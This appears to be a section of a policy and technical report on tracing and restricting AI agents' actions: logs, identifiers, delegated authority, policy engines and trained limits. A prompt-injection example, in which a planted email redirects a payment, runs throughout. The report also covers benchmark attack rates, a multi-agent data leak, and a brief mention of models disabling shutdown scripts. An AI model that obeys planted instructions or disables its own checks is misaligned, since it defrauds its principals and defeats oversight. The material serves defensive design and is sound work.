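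|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Copy of email M-77 | Someone changed the saved email to remove the planted instruction |
| Model provider | Copy of the prompt and response | The purchasing agent's software invented or left out a model output |
| Separate approval system | What the employee authorised | Someone raised the €5,000 limit after the theft |
| Bank | Signed receipt B-9 | The log has the wrong account, or no payment at all |

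Suppose the payment agent's log falsely listed the supplier's usual account as the destination of the €4,800. The bank's receipt would show that the money went to the account ending 3391. If the log omitted the payment, the firm would find a receipt with no matching entry. The bank could also number each customer's receipts in sequence, so that the firm couldn't withhold one from an auditor without leaving a gap.

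These comparisons can disprove a claim more easily than they can support it. If the approval system's records are complete, one bank-confirmed payment missing from them disproves the claim that "a person approved every payment". To support the claim, the firm would need outside records of every payment, including any that the agent made through another bank or a company card. Yue Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend sending important actions through a gateway that the agent doesn't control.

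Only the firm's own software can detect what the purchasing agent saves in its memory or whether a rule check ran. The firm could run its logger on hardware that certifies which program is running, which would make it harder to swap in a version that falsifies records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that a stolen certification key would defeat it.

A genuine receipt also doesn't mean that the payment was right. The bank received a properly authenticated request, so it would have signed a receipt for the theft. Comparing receipts with the agent's log every evening would not have revealed the theft, because both contained the same payment to the same account.

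## Linking actions to agents and the people behind them

The bank's receipt for the stolen €4,800 would identify the payment agent, because the bank checked that agent's credentials, but not the purchasing agent that asked for the transfer or the employee who set the limit. If several of the firm's agents shared those credentials, the receipt wouldn't even show which of them had paid the thief.

### What an identifier can attach to

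Online services mostly recognise visitors by an account, a secret key, a network address or the visiting program's description of itself. Each of these works poorly for agents:

- **Accounts.** If the purchasing agent logs in to the supplier's website as employee 204, the supplier can't tell whether the agent or the employee placed an order. Two agents on that account also look the same.
- **API keys.** Software uses these secret strings in place of a password. A key usually stands for one user or device at one service, so a malfunctioning agent that loses its key there can carry on elsewhere.
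- **Network addresses.** Many agents run on rented cloud machines. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that the cloud company and the agent's operator may both publish the same address as their own, with little to show who is really using it.
- **User-agent strings.** A program sends this line to a website to describe itself, and anyone can copy it. Some agents also have to describe themselves as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

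Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. An identifier can also attach to the model, the product or the principal:

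| Attached to | In the licence example | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model version behind the purchasing agent | Whether a known flaw affects it | Who built the agent and who gave it the task |
| Product | The purchasing agent as its maker sells it | Which company to contact about a fault | Which customer's copy made the request |
| Instance | The run that began at 09:00:00 | Which run read the planted email, and what to shut down | Whether anyone had authorised the payment |
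| Principal | Employee 204 and the firm | Who answers for the purchase | Which agent acted, or whether a person did |

Chan and colleagues' identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. They suggested linking it to the system card (the developer's account of what the system can do and how it was tested), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. If an agent made scam calls through a dozen sub-agents, an investigator with one sub-agent's ID could follow the links to the original agent, and from there to its user. But users can break such links by copying text by hand from one session into another.

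An ID also has to be hard to fake. Encrypted connections stop an attacker from altering it in transit, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. An attacker might still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the signature has to cover each message along with the ID.

Two years later, standards writers are mostly attaching identifiers to something larger than an instance. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives each agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. If 40 employees share a purchasing agent, all their tasks could carry the same identifier, and an investigator would then need the trace number to tell the tasks apart.

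### Delegating authority step by step

*Authenticated delegation* gives an agent limited authority in a form that an outside service can verify. This shows that the agent had permission to act, which an identifier doesn't.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, built their version on two protocols that are already common. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password, for example so that a calendar app can read airline bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. In the licence example, the process would work like this:

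1. The employee signs in to an identity provider, the service that checks the firm's logins. The provider issues a signed *ID token* that identifies the employee.
2. The employee registers the purchasing agent with the same provider. The resulting *agent-ID token* contains a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The employee signs a *delegation token*. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the limits on the task, an expiry time and a way to check whether the employee has withdrawn it.
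4. The purchasing agent presents the tokens when it asks a service to do something.
5. The service checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches this employee and this agent, and compares the request with the limits. If any check fails, it refuses.

The hashes prevent a thief from using the employee's delegation token with a different agent. Kasselman and colleagues also want agents to have short-lived credentials tied to a private key that the agent has to prove it holds, which makes copied credentials less useful. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal them. These measures wouldn't have prevented the licence theft, because nobody stole a credential.

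South and colleagues argue that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into structured rules about specific resources, such as accounts and folders, and that the user then check those rules. For example, "Renew the licence" might become "pay up to €5,000 to the account on file for this supplier". A busy employee could still miss an error in the translation, especially if the rules are long.

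**Recording approval.** Kasselman and colleagues' draft requires the agent to obtain a grant from an *authorisation server*, the service that issues permissions. The server could ask the employee directly, for example through a notification on their phone. A click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as authorisation.

In an invented case by Yue Zhao and colleagues, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment, through a grant that specifies the recipient and a hash of the attachment. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. The email therefore violated the policy, although the employee may well have meant to send it. A grant can cover several documents for one recipient, so the policy doesn't require a separate approval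 for each email.

### Shrinking authority at each handover

The purchasing agent could forward its own token to the payment agent. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because someone who finds the token, for example in a log file, could use it for a larger payment. They recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one. One type, the *transaction token*, is valid only for a single transaction with fixed details, so an attacker can't raise the amount.

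In the licence example, the two agents' authority might look like this:

| Limit | Purchasing agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Renew one licence and arrange payment | Make one transfer |
| Payee | The account on file for this supplier | The same account |
| Amount | Up to €5,000 | Exactly €4,800 |
| Expiry | End of the day | Five minutes after issue |
| Further delegation | To the payment agent only | None |

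Each limit on the right is at least as strict as the corresponding one on the left, and the authorisation server can check this automatically. If the planted instruction leads the purchasing agent to request a grant to pay the account ending 3391, the server compares that account with the one on file and rejects the request.

But the employee in the original example didn't specify a payee, so the server would have had nothing to compare and would have issued the grant. Narrowing a grant at each handover preserves the principal's limits but can't add missing ones.

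Spending limits also need a running total. Otherwise the purchasing agent could obtain two grants of €4,800, each below the limit, and spend €9,600. The server has to deduct every grant from the remaining allowance, which would leave €200 after the first.

South and colleagues suggest another safeguard for agents that talk to each other in ordinary language. The receiving agent restates its authority in a structured form, and either the user or the first agent approves it. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it has read-only access to two columns of a dataset. The payment agent could similarly reply "one transfer, €4,800, account ending 3391". A hijacked purchasing agent would approve this because it had supplied the account number, so the safeguard is of little use against hijacking unless the employee or the authorisation server gives the approval.

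A handover can also hide who was involved. In Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, an access token has one field for the agent and another for the user it acts for, so the bank could see the payment agent and employee 204. The bank wouldn't see the purchasing agent unless the token also listed earlier agents in the chain, which OAuth's token exchange standard allows but doesn't require.

Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's minimum audit fields cover the action an agent requested but, like OpenTelemetry's default settings, omit details such as the recipient.

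### OAuth, verifiable credentials and signed requests in 2026

**OAuth extensions** are the most natural choice for a firm that already uses OAuth for its staff. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The draft is still a work in progress and is not binding.

Ordinary practice seems to fall well short of tracing each action to an agent. IAMDevBox, a website for developers, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. Only 8.5% of them used OAuth, while 53% relied on fixed API keys. These keys work for anyone who obtains them, often for a long time, and don't show which agent used them.

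**Verifiable credentials** are signed statements that the holder can present without going through a central provider each time. The holder can also disclose only part of a credential, so the bank might learn that an authorised employee of the firm had approved a payment of up to €5,000, but not which employee. South and colleagues think this improves privacy, but that OpenID Connect has better-tested ways to renew and withdraw permissions. They expect combinations of the two to be the most practical, such as an agent-ID token containing a verifiable credential.

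**Signed web requests** address the simpler problem of how a website can tell a genuine agent from an impostor. Under Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, an agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes that address. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise the same operator next time.

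A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, but a dishonest operator can abandon one address and start again with another.

A minimal signature covers the website's name but not the page address or the data the agent sends. Someone who captured a signed request to look up a price could therefore reuse the signature on an order to the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent that places orders should also sign the page address and a hash of the order.

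Companies have started using Web Bot Auth before the IETF has finished it. *Web Bot Auth directory*, documentation from the website-testing company Lumar, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was signing requests in production and that Amazon's agent service signed them by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, could verify the signatures. Lumar still considered the protocol niche on the open web.

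According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some requests from its web-browsing agent, and websites should keep checking network addresses as well. All the signed requests appear under a single Google address, so a website can confirm that Google's agent is visiting but can't tell from the signature which user sent it.

### What a registry adds

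A signature shows that the same key is in use as last time, and a registry can show whose key it is. The registry can also list the operator's contact details, the agent's model and version, its safety certificates and whether any have been withdrawn. A bank that receives a suspicious request from an unfamiliar agent could use the registry to find out whom to call.

Private registries can be simple. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each entry includes a permanent number, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, the human operator linked to it, and its published work. A journal could ask for the number when an author submits a paper and look up the rest.

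An ID number does not prove identity, because anyone can type it into a form. Chan and colleagues made this criticism of ORCID, a similar numbering system for human researchers, which cannot reliably verify that a number belongs to the person who gives it. A registry of agents would have the same problem unless each entry included a public key for checking the agent's signatures.

A *federated* directory has no central list. In Web Bot Auth, for example, every operator publishes its own keys, and each website decides which operators to trust. This makes it easy to join, but nobody checks the operator's identity or the agent's quality. A website that wants these checks has to do them itself or rely on a company like Cloudflare.

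China is exploring a state-run register tied to developer details and compliance certificates, which could make those checks a condition of entry. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reported a plan to build a national platform, but the Implementation Opinions are worded less firmly.

CGTN (2026), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, reported that a national system gives each humanoid robot in China a 29-digit identity code. This is a limited precedent for software agents, because a robot is a single object with a fairly clear beginning and end, while a user can copy a software agent in seconds, run 1,000 instances of it and replace its model overnight. A register of agents would have to specify which of these changes requires a new code.

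The national standards on agents' identity codes and identity management could supply such rules, but they are only guidance. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reported that officials presented them in June 2026 as a response to weak traceability and identity management, among other problems. At that point there was no international consensus on managing agents' identities, so an agent with a Chinese code may still need a different identity abroad.

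A state-run register has the advantage of authority. It can require developers to prove who they are and, with one entry, notify every bank and platform that an agent's certificate is no longer valid. A private registry can notify only the services that choose to consult it.

But a certificate applies only to the tested version, and information about AI systems goes out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. Even if the purchasing agent had been registered, certified and up to date at the time of the theft, the planted instruction might still have worked.

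### The dispute over compulsory identification

The main argument for requiring agents to carry identifiers is accountability. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Nobody needed an identifier to link that chatbot to the airline, because it was on the airline's own website. But an agent that phones a pensioner or moves money between accounts may give no indication of who runs it.

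Chan and colleagues therefore thought IDs most justified for agents that make large financial transactions or contact people. They were cautious and recommended limited experiments in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with a cap on requests.

The argument from fraud prevention is weaker. A scammer can run an agent at home without an ID, or borrow one from somebody else. Requiring IDs would stop scam calls only if phone companies refused to connect agents without them. Chan and colleagues concede that even when an agent has an ID, police could often trace its network address through internet providers, so the ID might mainly save time.

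Enforcement also affects people who don't use agents. To catch an agent that poses as a person, a website has to check whether its visitors are human, and the puzzles used for this are becoming less reliable as AI improves. Their likely replacement is a credential that proves a visitor is a person. Privacy-preserving versions exist, but a poorly designed one would take away ordinary visitors' anonymity.

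**Anonymity.** An agent that uses the same ID everywhere leaves a trail similar to that of tracking cookies, and a personal assistant's trail could reveal a great deal about its owner. Under OpenID Connect, the identity provider can also see which services an agent contacts. South and colleagues mention a partial remedy in which the agent has a different pseudonym at each service. The provider could still connect the pseudonyms, so an investigator could find the owner, but so could anyone who hacked or pressured the provider.

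People who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to switch to a large company's product. Crawlbase argues that web access is already splitting into signed and unsigned lanes controlled by gatekeepers. It points out that, on the same day in July 2025, Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its verification programme, started blocking AI crawlers by default and began a trial of charging them for access.

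Crawlbase sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint has some merit. According to CHEQ, a company that sells bot detection, Shopify gives signed agents higher request limits and access to certain actions. Anyone can publish a key for free, but getting onto the approved lists of a few large companies may be much harder for an unknown developer. Chan and colleagues hoped for something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that made it easy for small websites to get security certificates.

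If every agent depends on one register or identity provider, an outage there can stop all of them. Short-lived credentials make this worse. If credentials last ten minutes, an hour-long outage leaves every agent without a valid one. Anyone who stole the provider's signing key could impersonate any agent the provider had registered, and the owners might struggle to prove their innocence. For this reason, Chan and colleagues warned against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Federated directories limit how far one failure can spread, but some of their many operators will probably protect their keys badly.

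Most of these drawbacks come from requiring identification everywhere, so it would be better to require it only for particular actions. Banks already have to identify their customers for certain transactions. A bank could reasonably refuse a large transfer unless the agent proved which principal had authorised it, for which account and up to what amount. The supplier has no comparable reason to identify everyone who reads the prices on its website.

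## Restricting actions with rules outside the model

A bank that asks for proof of authority also needs software that checks each transfer against that authority before the money moves. The firm needs a similar check on everything else its agents do, and it has to work regardless of the model's inputs or reasoning.

Firms commonly use four kinds of restriction, and the licence theft gets past the first three:

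| Restriction | What it limits | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The tools, files, commands and websites an agent can use | None: the purchasing agent can't reach the bank, but it may ask the payment agent |
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | What the agent's programs can reach on the machine and the network | None: the payment uses an approved connection |
| Spending limit | The total an agent may spend on purchases, or on calls to its own model | None: €4,800 is below €5,000 |
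| Policy engine | Each tool call, judged by its details and by earlier events | Stops the payment if a rule covers the payee |

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes how a developer can add several of these restrictions without rewriting every tool. Before each tool call, the software compares the call with lists of allowed folders, commands and web domains, and a separate check keeps a running total of what the agent's model calls cost. The software should check whether a request is authorised before counting it against a limit, or unauthorised requests could use up the allowance.

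Permissions and sandboxes are coarse controls that mostly allow or block whole channels. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an agent is allowed to send email, and a planted instruction can make it send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. A policy engine can be more selective because it checks each message's recipient and contents.

### Three conditions for a reliable checker

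Security engineers call a program that must approve every action a *reference monitor*. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three conditions for such a program, and they apply equally to one that monitors an AI agent.

**The rule checker must intercept every action**, a requirement engineers call *complete mediation*. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a policy engine that intercepts tool calls and web requests as they leave the agent's software. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses it. The payment agent has a similar gap if it accepts requests from several other agents, because a rule on the purchasing agent's handovers doesn't cover requests from the others. The payee check should therefore run again just before the bank transfer.

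Palumbo and colleagues add that the checker's information must be accurate. If nothing records that an email came from outside the firm, a rule about outside content will never apply to it.

**The agent must not be able to change the checker.** An agent that could change it might disable it, as models described in Framework 3.0 disabled their shutdown scripts. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a checker that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads its main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself during a task, but it can't loosen the ones it inherited. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore weaken only the rules the agent added.

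**The part of the system that enforces the rules must be simple enough to verify.** ActPlane keeps its rule translator outside this trusted part, so a bug in the translator can't weaken the inherited rules. Plug-ins reduce simplicity because each one adds new code and permissions to the part the firm has to trust, as Li and colleagues point out.

A correct engine can still enforce a faulty policy. Even the policy used for an experiment in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Tether has a language model try to prove that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a specified bad state, or find a sequence that does. The model writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step and reject a faulty proof. But the proof covers only the bad states that someone has specified.

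### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite point in the run and nothing afterwards could correct it. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*, a technical term that doesn't imply the rules make anyone safer.

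A run is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, …, and P is the set of runs that obey the rule. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a *bad prefix*, an opening stretch a₁ … aₙ that leaves the run outside P whatever actions follow.

This is because the monitor can use only the actions taken so far. Suppose a forbidden run has no bad prefix, meaning that at every point it could still turn into a permitted one. If the monitor halts the run at some point, it will also halt a permitted run that began the same way, and if it never halts the run, it allows the forbidden run.

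In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proved a version of this result for software that checks an agent's tool calls and can block one without ending the task. Such a checker can enforce a rule without blocking compliant actions only if the rule is a safety property and the checker has enough memory to recognise a bad prefix. Three possible rules for the purchasing agent illustrate these conditions.

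A policy engine can enforce a rule such as "No payment above €1,000 to a new payee without approval." Every violation happens at a particular payment, and to detect it the engine needs only the amount, the list of earlier payees and the record of approvals.

Like the spending limit, this rule needs a running total, or an agent could send the €4,800 as five payments of €960. If c is the cap, the engine allows a payment of v to payee k on day w only when

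spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

Ray gives a cap of this kind as an example, in which a trusted clock rather than the agent determines the day. With a daily cap, an agent could still send €960 a day for five days, so the firm also has to decide how long a payee counts as new.

No monitor of this kind can enforce the rule "always notify the user eventually", because however long the agent has stayed silent, it could still send the notice later, so there is never a definite violation. A deadline solves this problem. If the rule is "notify the user within ten minutes of a payment", the agent has violated it once ten minutes pass without a notice.

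Even if the rule sets a deadline for the notice, the monitor can't keep the deadline from passing, and by then the agent has already made the payment. The firm could instead forbid the agent to make another payment until it has sent the notice for the previous one. The firm could also have ordinary software send the notice, which is simpler and doesn't depend on the agent.

A checker that can read the agent's whole plan in advance can handle some "eventually" rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) works with agents that write their plan as a short program before acting. It converts the program into a map of its possible steps and checks that every path includes the required step, such as closing an incident ticket. If a path doesn't, the model receives that path as an example and can repair the plan.

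This check makes no tool calls, so it rejects a bad plan before the plan does any harm. But CaMeLoT accounts for every number of times a loop might run, so it also rejects some plans that would have been fine. A plan that includes a notice can still fail if the mail server is down.

A policy engine can't enforce a rule such as "Act in line with social values", because the rule doesn't identify any tool, amount or sequence of actions as a violation. A firm could ask an AI model to judge each action, but the protection would then be only as reliable as the model's judgement.

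Ray discusses a milder case, a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Software can check the recipient against a list, but someone or something has to judge whether the text contains personal information. The available evidence limits how good the trade-off between missing violations and blocking permitted emails can be, and adding software that uses the same evidence cannot raise that limit. A rule about social values becomes enforceable only if someone replaces it with specific forbidden actions.

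### A policy for the purchasing agent

The three classes of decision in China's Implementation Opinions are a reasonable way to organise a policy. For the purchasing agent, a short one might look like this:

```
# Only the user decides
forbid change_supplier_account
forbid raise_spending_limit
forbid accept_new_licence_terms

# The agent needs authorisation
forbid hand_over_payment
    when new_payee(account)
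    and  paid_to(account) + amount > 1000
    and  not approved_by_user(account, amount)
allow hand_over_payment
    when account == account_on_file(task.supplier)
    and  spent(task) + amount <= task.limit

# The agent decides
allow read_email, read_supplier_file, compare_prices
allow send_message when recipient == task.user

# Everything else
block
```

The engine applies the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither.

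In the licence trace, steps 1 to 4 would happen as before, ending with the request to hand over the payment. At step 5, the engine would block the call because the payee is new, the total is above €1,000 and there is no approval. Step 6, the handover to the payment agent, would not happen. The agent would receive the reason for the refusal and could ask the employee what to do.

The planted instruction might also make the agent look for another way to pay. If the agent tried to change the supplier's account, the first rule would stop it. If it tried to make five payments of €960, the "allow" rule would not match, because the account isn't on file.

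The policy works only if its facts come from outside the model. The supplier's name should come from the firm's licence register and the account from its accounting system, since a model that had read the email might supply the thief's details for both. *Trident* (2026) describes a checker that permits only certain sequences of calls and takes the same precaution. Its monitor keeps its own record of each value and doesn't rely on a model's statements about where a value came from.

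The policy also inconveniences honest suppliers. If the supplier really does change banks, someone in the finance department has to update the file and the employee has to approve the first payment. If a thief fools both of them, the policy will allow the payment.

### AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL

Researchers published three influential designs in 2025. The simplest is *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. For example, a bank transfer might trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the task, substitute another action, or tell the model to reconsider.

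Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. With hand-written rules, it intercepted more than 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. It also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of household-robot task and every violation in eight driving scenarios. The researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so those results show that the AgentSpec language can express useful rules, but not that a firm would think of the right rules beforehand.

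*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that different tasks need different permissions. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task, listing the permitted tools and parameters. Ordinary software then blocks everything the policy doesn't allow.

The agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another tool, so the model can propose changes to the policy. A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, determines whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version because planted text could lead the updating model to loosen the rules. The solver is meant to prevent this without approval.

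Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of runs without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even with every proposed policy expansion approved. With the initial policy alone, 2.5% succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a careful person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

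A narrower policy isn't necessarily safer, though. Suppose the first policy for the licence renewal allowed a payment to any account. After the agent read the email, the updating model might restrict payments to the account ending 3391. The solver would classify this as a reduction in permissions, so the change would take effect without approval, and the agent could then pay only the thief's account.

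Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. If a web page tricks an agent into choosing the attacker's hotel from several valid options, the booking looks normal. Shi and colleagues left two tasks of this kind out of their tests.

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to keep planted text away from the model that makes the plan. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and other untrusted material. A separate program carries out the plan and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.

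In the licence renewal, the first model might write a plan to open the email, extract the amount and account number, and hand over the payment. The planted instruction couldn't add a step, because the planning model would never receive it, but it could still change the account number. CaMeL would then send the money to the thief's account unless a rule accepted only account numbers from the supplier file. Such a rule would block the payment because the number's label would show that it came from an outside email.

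*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) showed that this protection can fail between agents even if each agent runs CaMeL. In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well as the colleague.

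The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no extra rules about data, so these results come only from protecting the plan.

CaMeL's own software is another possible weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a comparable agent built on an interpreter with a formal proof of correctness, and identifies gaps in CaMeL's defences.

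### What the protection costs

FORGE, a 2026 policy engine by Palumbo and colleagues, lets rules refer to everything that may have influenced an action, including messages from other agents. The team tested two policies on AgentDojo. The stricter one blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. The looser one checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from.

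| Test | Attacks or hazards without the restriction | With it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 78.57%, depending on the hazard | 0% | 58.62% | 54.26% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Baseline | About the same |
| Multi-CaMeL, multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | Baseline | Lower, but only modestly for the strongest models |
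| FORGE, AgentDojo, looser policy | 14.1% | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, stricter policy | 14.1% | 0.6% | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, airline customer service | No attacks in this test | No attacks in this test | 74.7% | 81.5% |

The attack success rates aren't comparable between systems, because the researchers used different attacks and baselines. FORGE's baseline already included a simple defence that repeats the user's request. The Progent and FORGE tests on AgentDojo used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, resisted more attacks by itself, and Progent reduced its attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

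FORGE's two policies differ by only 0.3 percentage points in successful attacks, but the stricter one nearly halves the number of completed tasks. This makes the stricter policy a poor choice for most firms. For example, an agent that can't arrange a payment after reading an email would be of little use for supplier invoices.

The airline result is more encouraging. The agents had to follow an airline's written rules on bookings, refunds and baggage, which they sometimes broke. When FORGE blocked a forbidden action, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake. The completion rate rose for two of the three models tested but fell slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

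Checking rules takes little time. AgentSpec's checks took between one and three milliseconds in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. FORGE's median decision took less than one millisecond. Most of the delay comes from agents retrying after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.70 seconds with FORGE's looser policy and 5.93 seconds without it. Progent also enforces its policy quickly, but it needs extra model calls to write and update that policy.

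### Harm from individually permitted steps

An agent can do serious damage through a series of steps that are each allowed. For example, it may have good reasons to read a confidential file, read a document from an outside company and send an email to that company. If the document contains a planted instruction, those three steps can leak the file.

A rule that checks one call at a time can't catch this without also blocking something useful. FORGE records which earlier events may have influenced each action, directly or through other events. A firm can then write a rule that blocks emails to outsiders if they depend on both untrusted material and confidential data. In a small test, an agent with only a written warning against leaks sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, but in none with FORGE.

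These links can connect several agents, so having one agent read the data and another send it won't necessarily hide the leak. But FORGE has to treat a model's output as dependent on everything in its prompt, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. An agent that opened a confidential file early in a long task may therefore be unable to email outsiders for the rest of the task, even about something unrelated.

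*Bounded Agents* (2026) takes a coarser approach and checks combinations of action types instead of following the data. Its check also takes less than a millisecond, not counting network delays and the time to fetch the policy. *Trident* lists the sequences of calls that the agent is allowed to make. This works best for routine jobs, because an unusual but legitimate order of steps would need a new entry in the policy.

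All of these methods depend on someone foreseeing the dangerous combination and on one checker monitoring all of it. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the thief's account number in its memory today and uses it in a new task next week. An engine that starts each task with an empty history could not trace the number back to the email. If a firm's agent and a supplier's agent each carry out half of a harmful plan, each firm's engine may have too little information to block it.

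### Turning legal duties into rules

Laws are rarely written in a form that a policy engine can use, so they have to be translated into rules, and a translation error can make an agent reliably follow the wrong rule. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of translation by asking OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules for six traffic laws. The model's rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight.

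The failures were ordinary drafting errors. The model didn't specify the correct behaviour for two scenarios at traffic lights, and its rule for the law that limits speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain applied only in the fast lane. One of the rules that passed was also poor. It avoided collisions by stopping the car abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following and overtaking.

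The model's rules for household robots had similar problems. The model turned a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause unsafe results into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another rule was supposed to keep lit candles away from unsafe places but didn't check whether a candle was lit. About 96% of the actions the robot rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions.

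A lawyer would have trouble writing rules for some duties too. The AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a biometric match. A policy engine can easily check that two different accounts have confirmed it. It can't check whether those people are competent, unless the firm keeps a list of staff who are, or whether the second person did more than copy the first. The duty to suspend a system when there is reason to think it presents a risk is even harder to write as a rule, because no tool call marks when such a reason arises.

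Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that at least one rule covers each requirement in the original text, and that the text justifies each rule. The first check would catch a missing rule for traffic lights, and the second would catch the ban on watering plants. A hurried reviewer could easily approve the faulty speed limit rule, though, because a rule for the fast lane covers part of the law. Running the rule on test cases, including a car in the slow lane in fog, would be better for finding that mistake.

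## Restricting actions by trained limits, filters and human approval

A policy engine needs rules that specify exactly what they forbid, but many restrictions on agents are too vague for that. No written rule can settle whether "clean up my old files" permits an agent to delete files that a colleague still uses. Firms leave such judgements to the agent's own model, to a second model that checks the first, or to a person, and all three make mistakes.

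### Limits trained into a model

Developers usually train limits into a model in three steps:

1. They describe how the model should behave, for example that it should ask before deleting anything it didn't create.
2. They train the model on example tasks with good responses, which it learns to imitate.
3. They have the model attempt many more tasks while people or other models score the results. Training then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

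Training gives an agent a tendency that, unlike a written rule, can carry over to situations nobody foresaw. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company cautioned that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

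A regulator can read a policy engine's rule, run it on a test case and expect the same answer the next day. A trained limit cannot be read in this way because it is spread across the model's weights along with everything else the model has learned, and nobody can identify which weights prevent payments to strangers. The developer may publish a description of the intended behaviour, but this does not show what the training produced.

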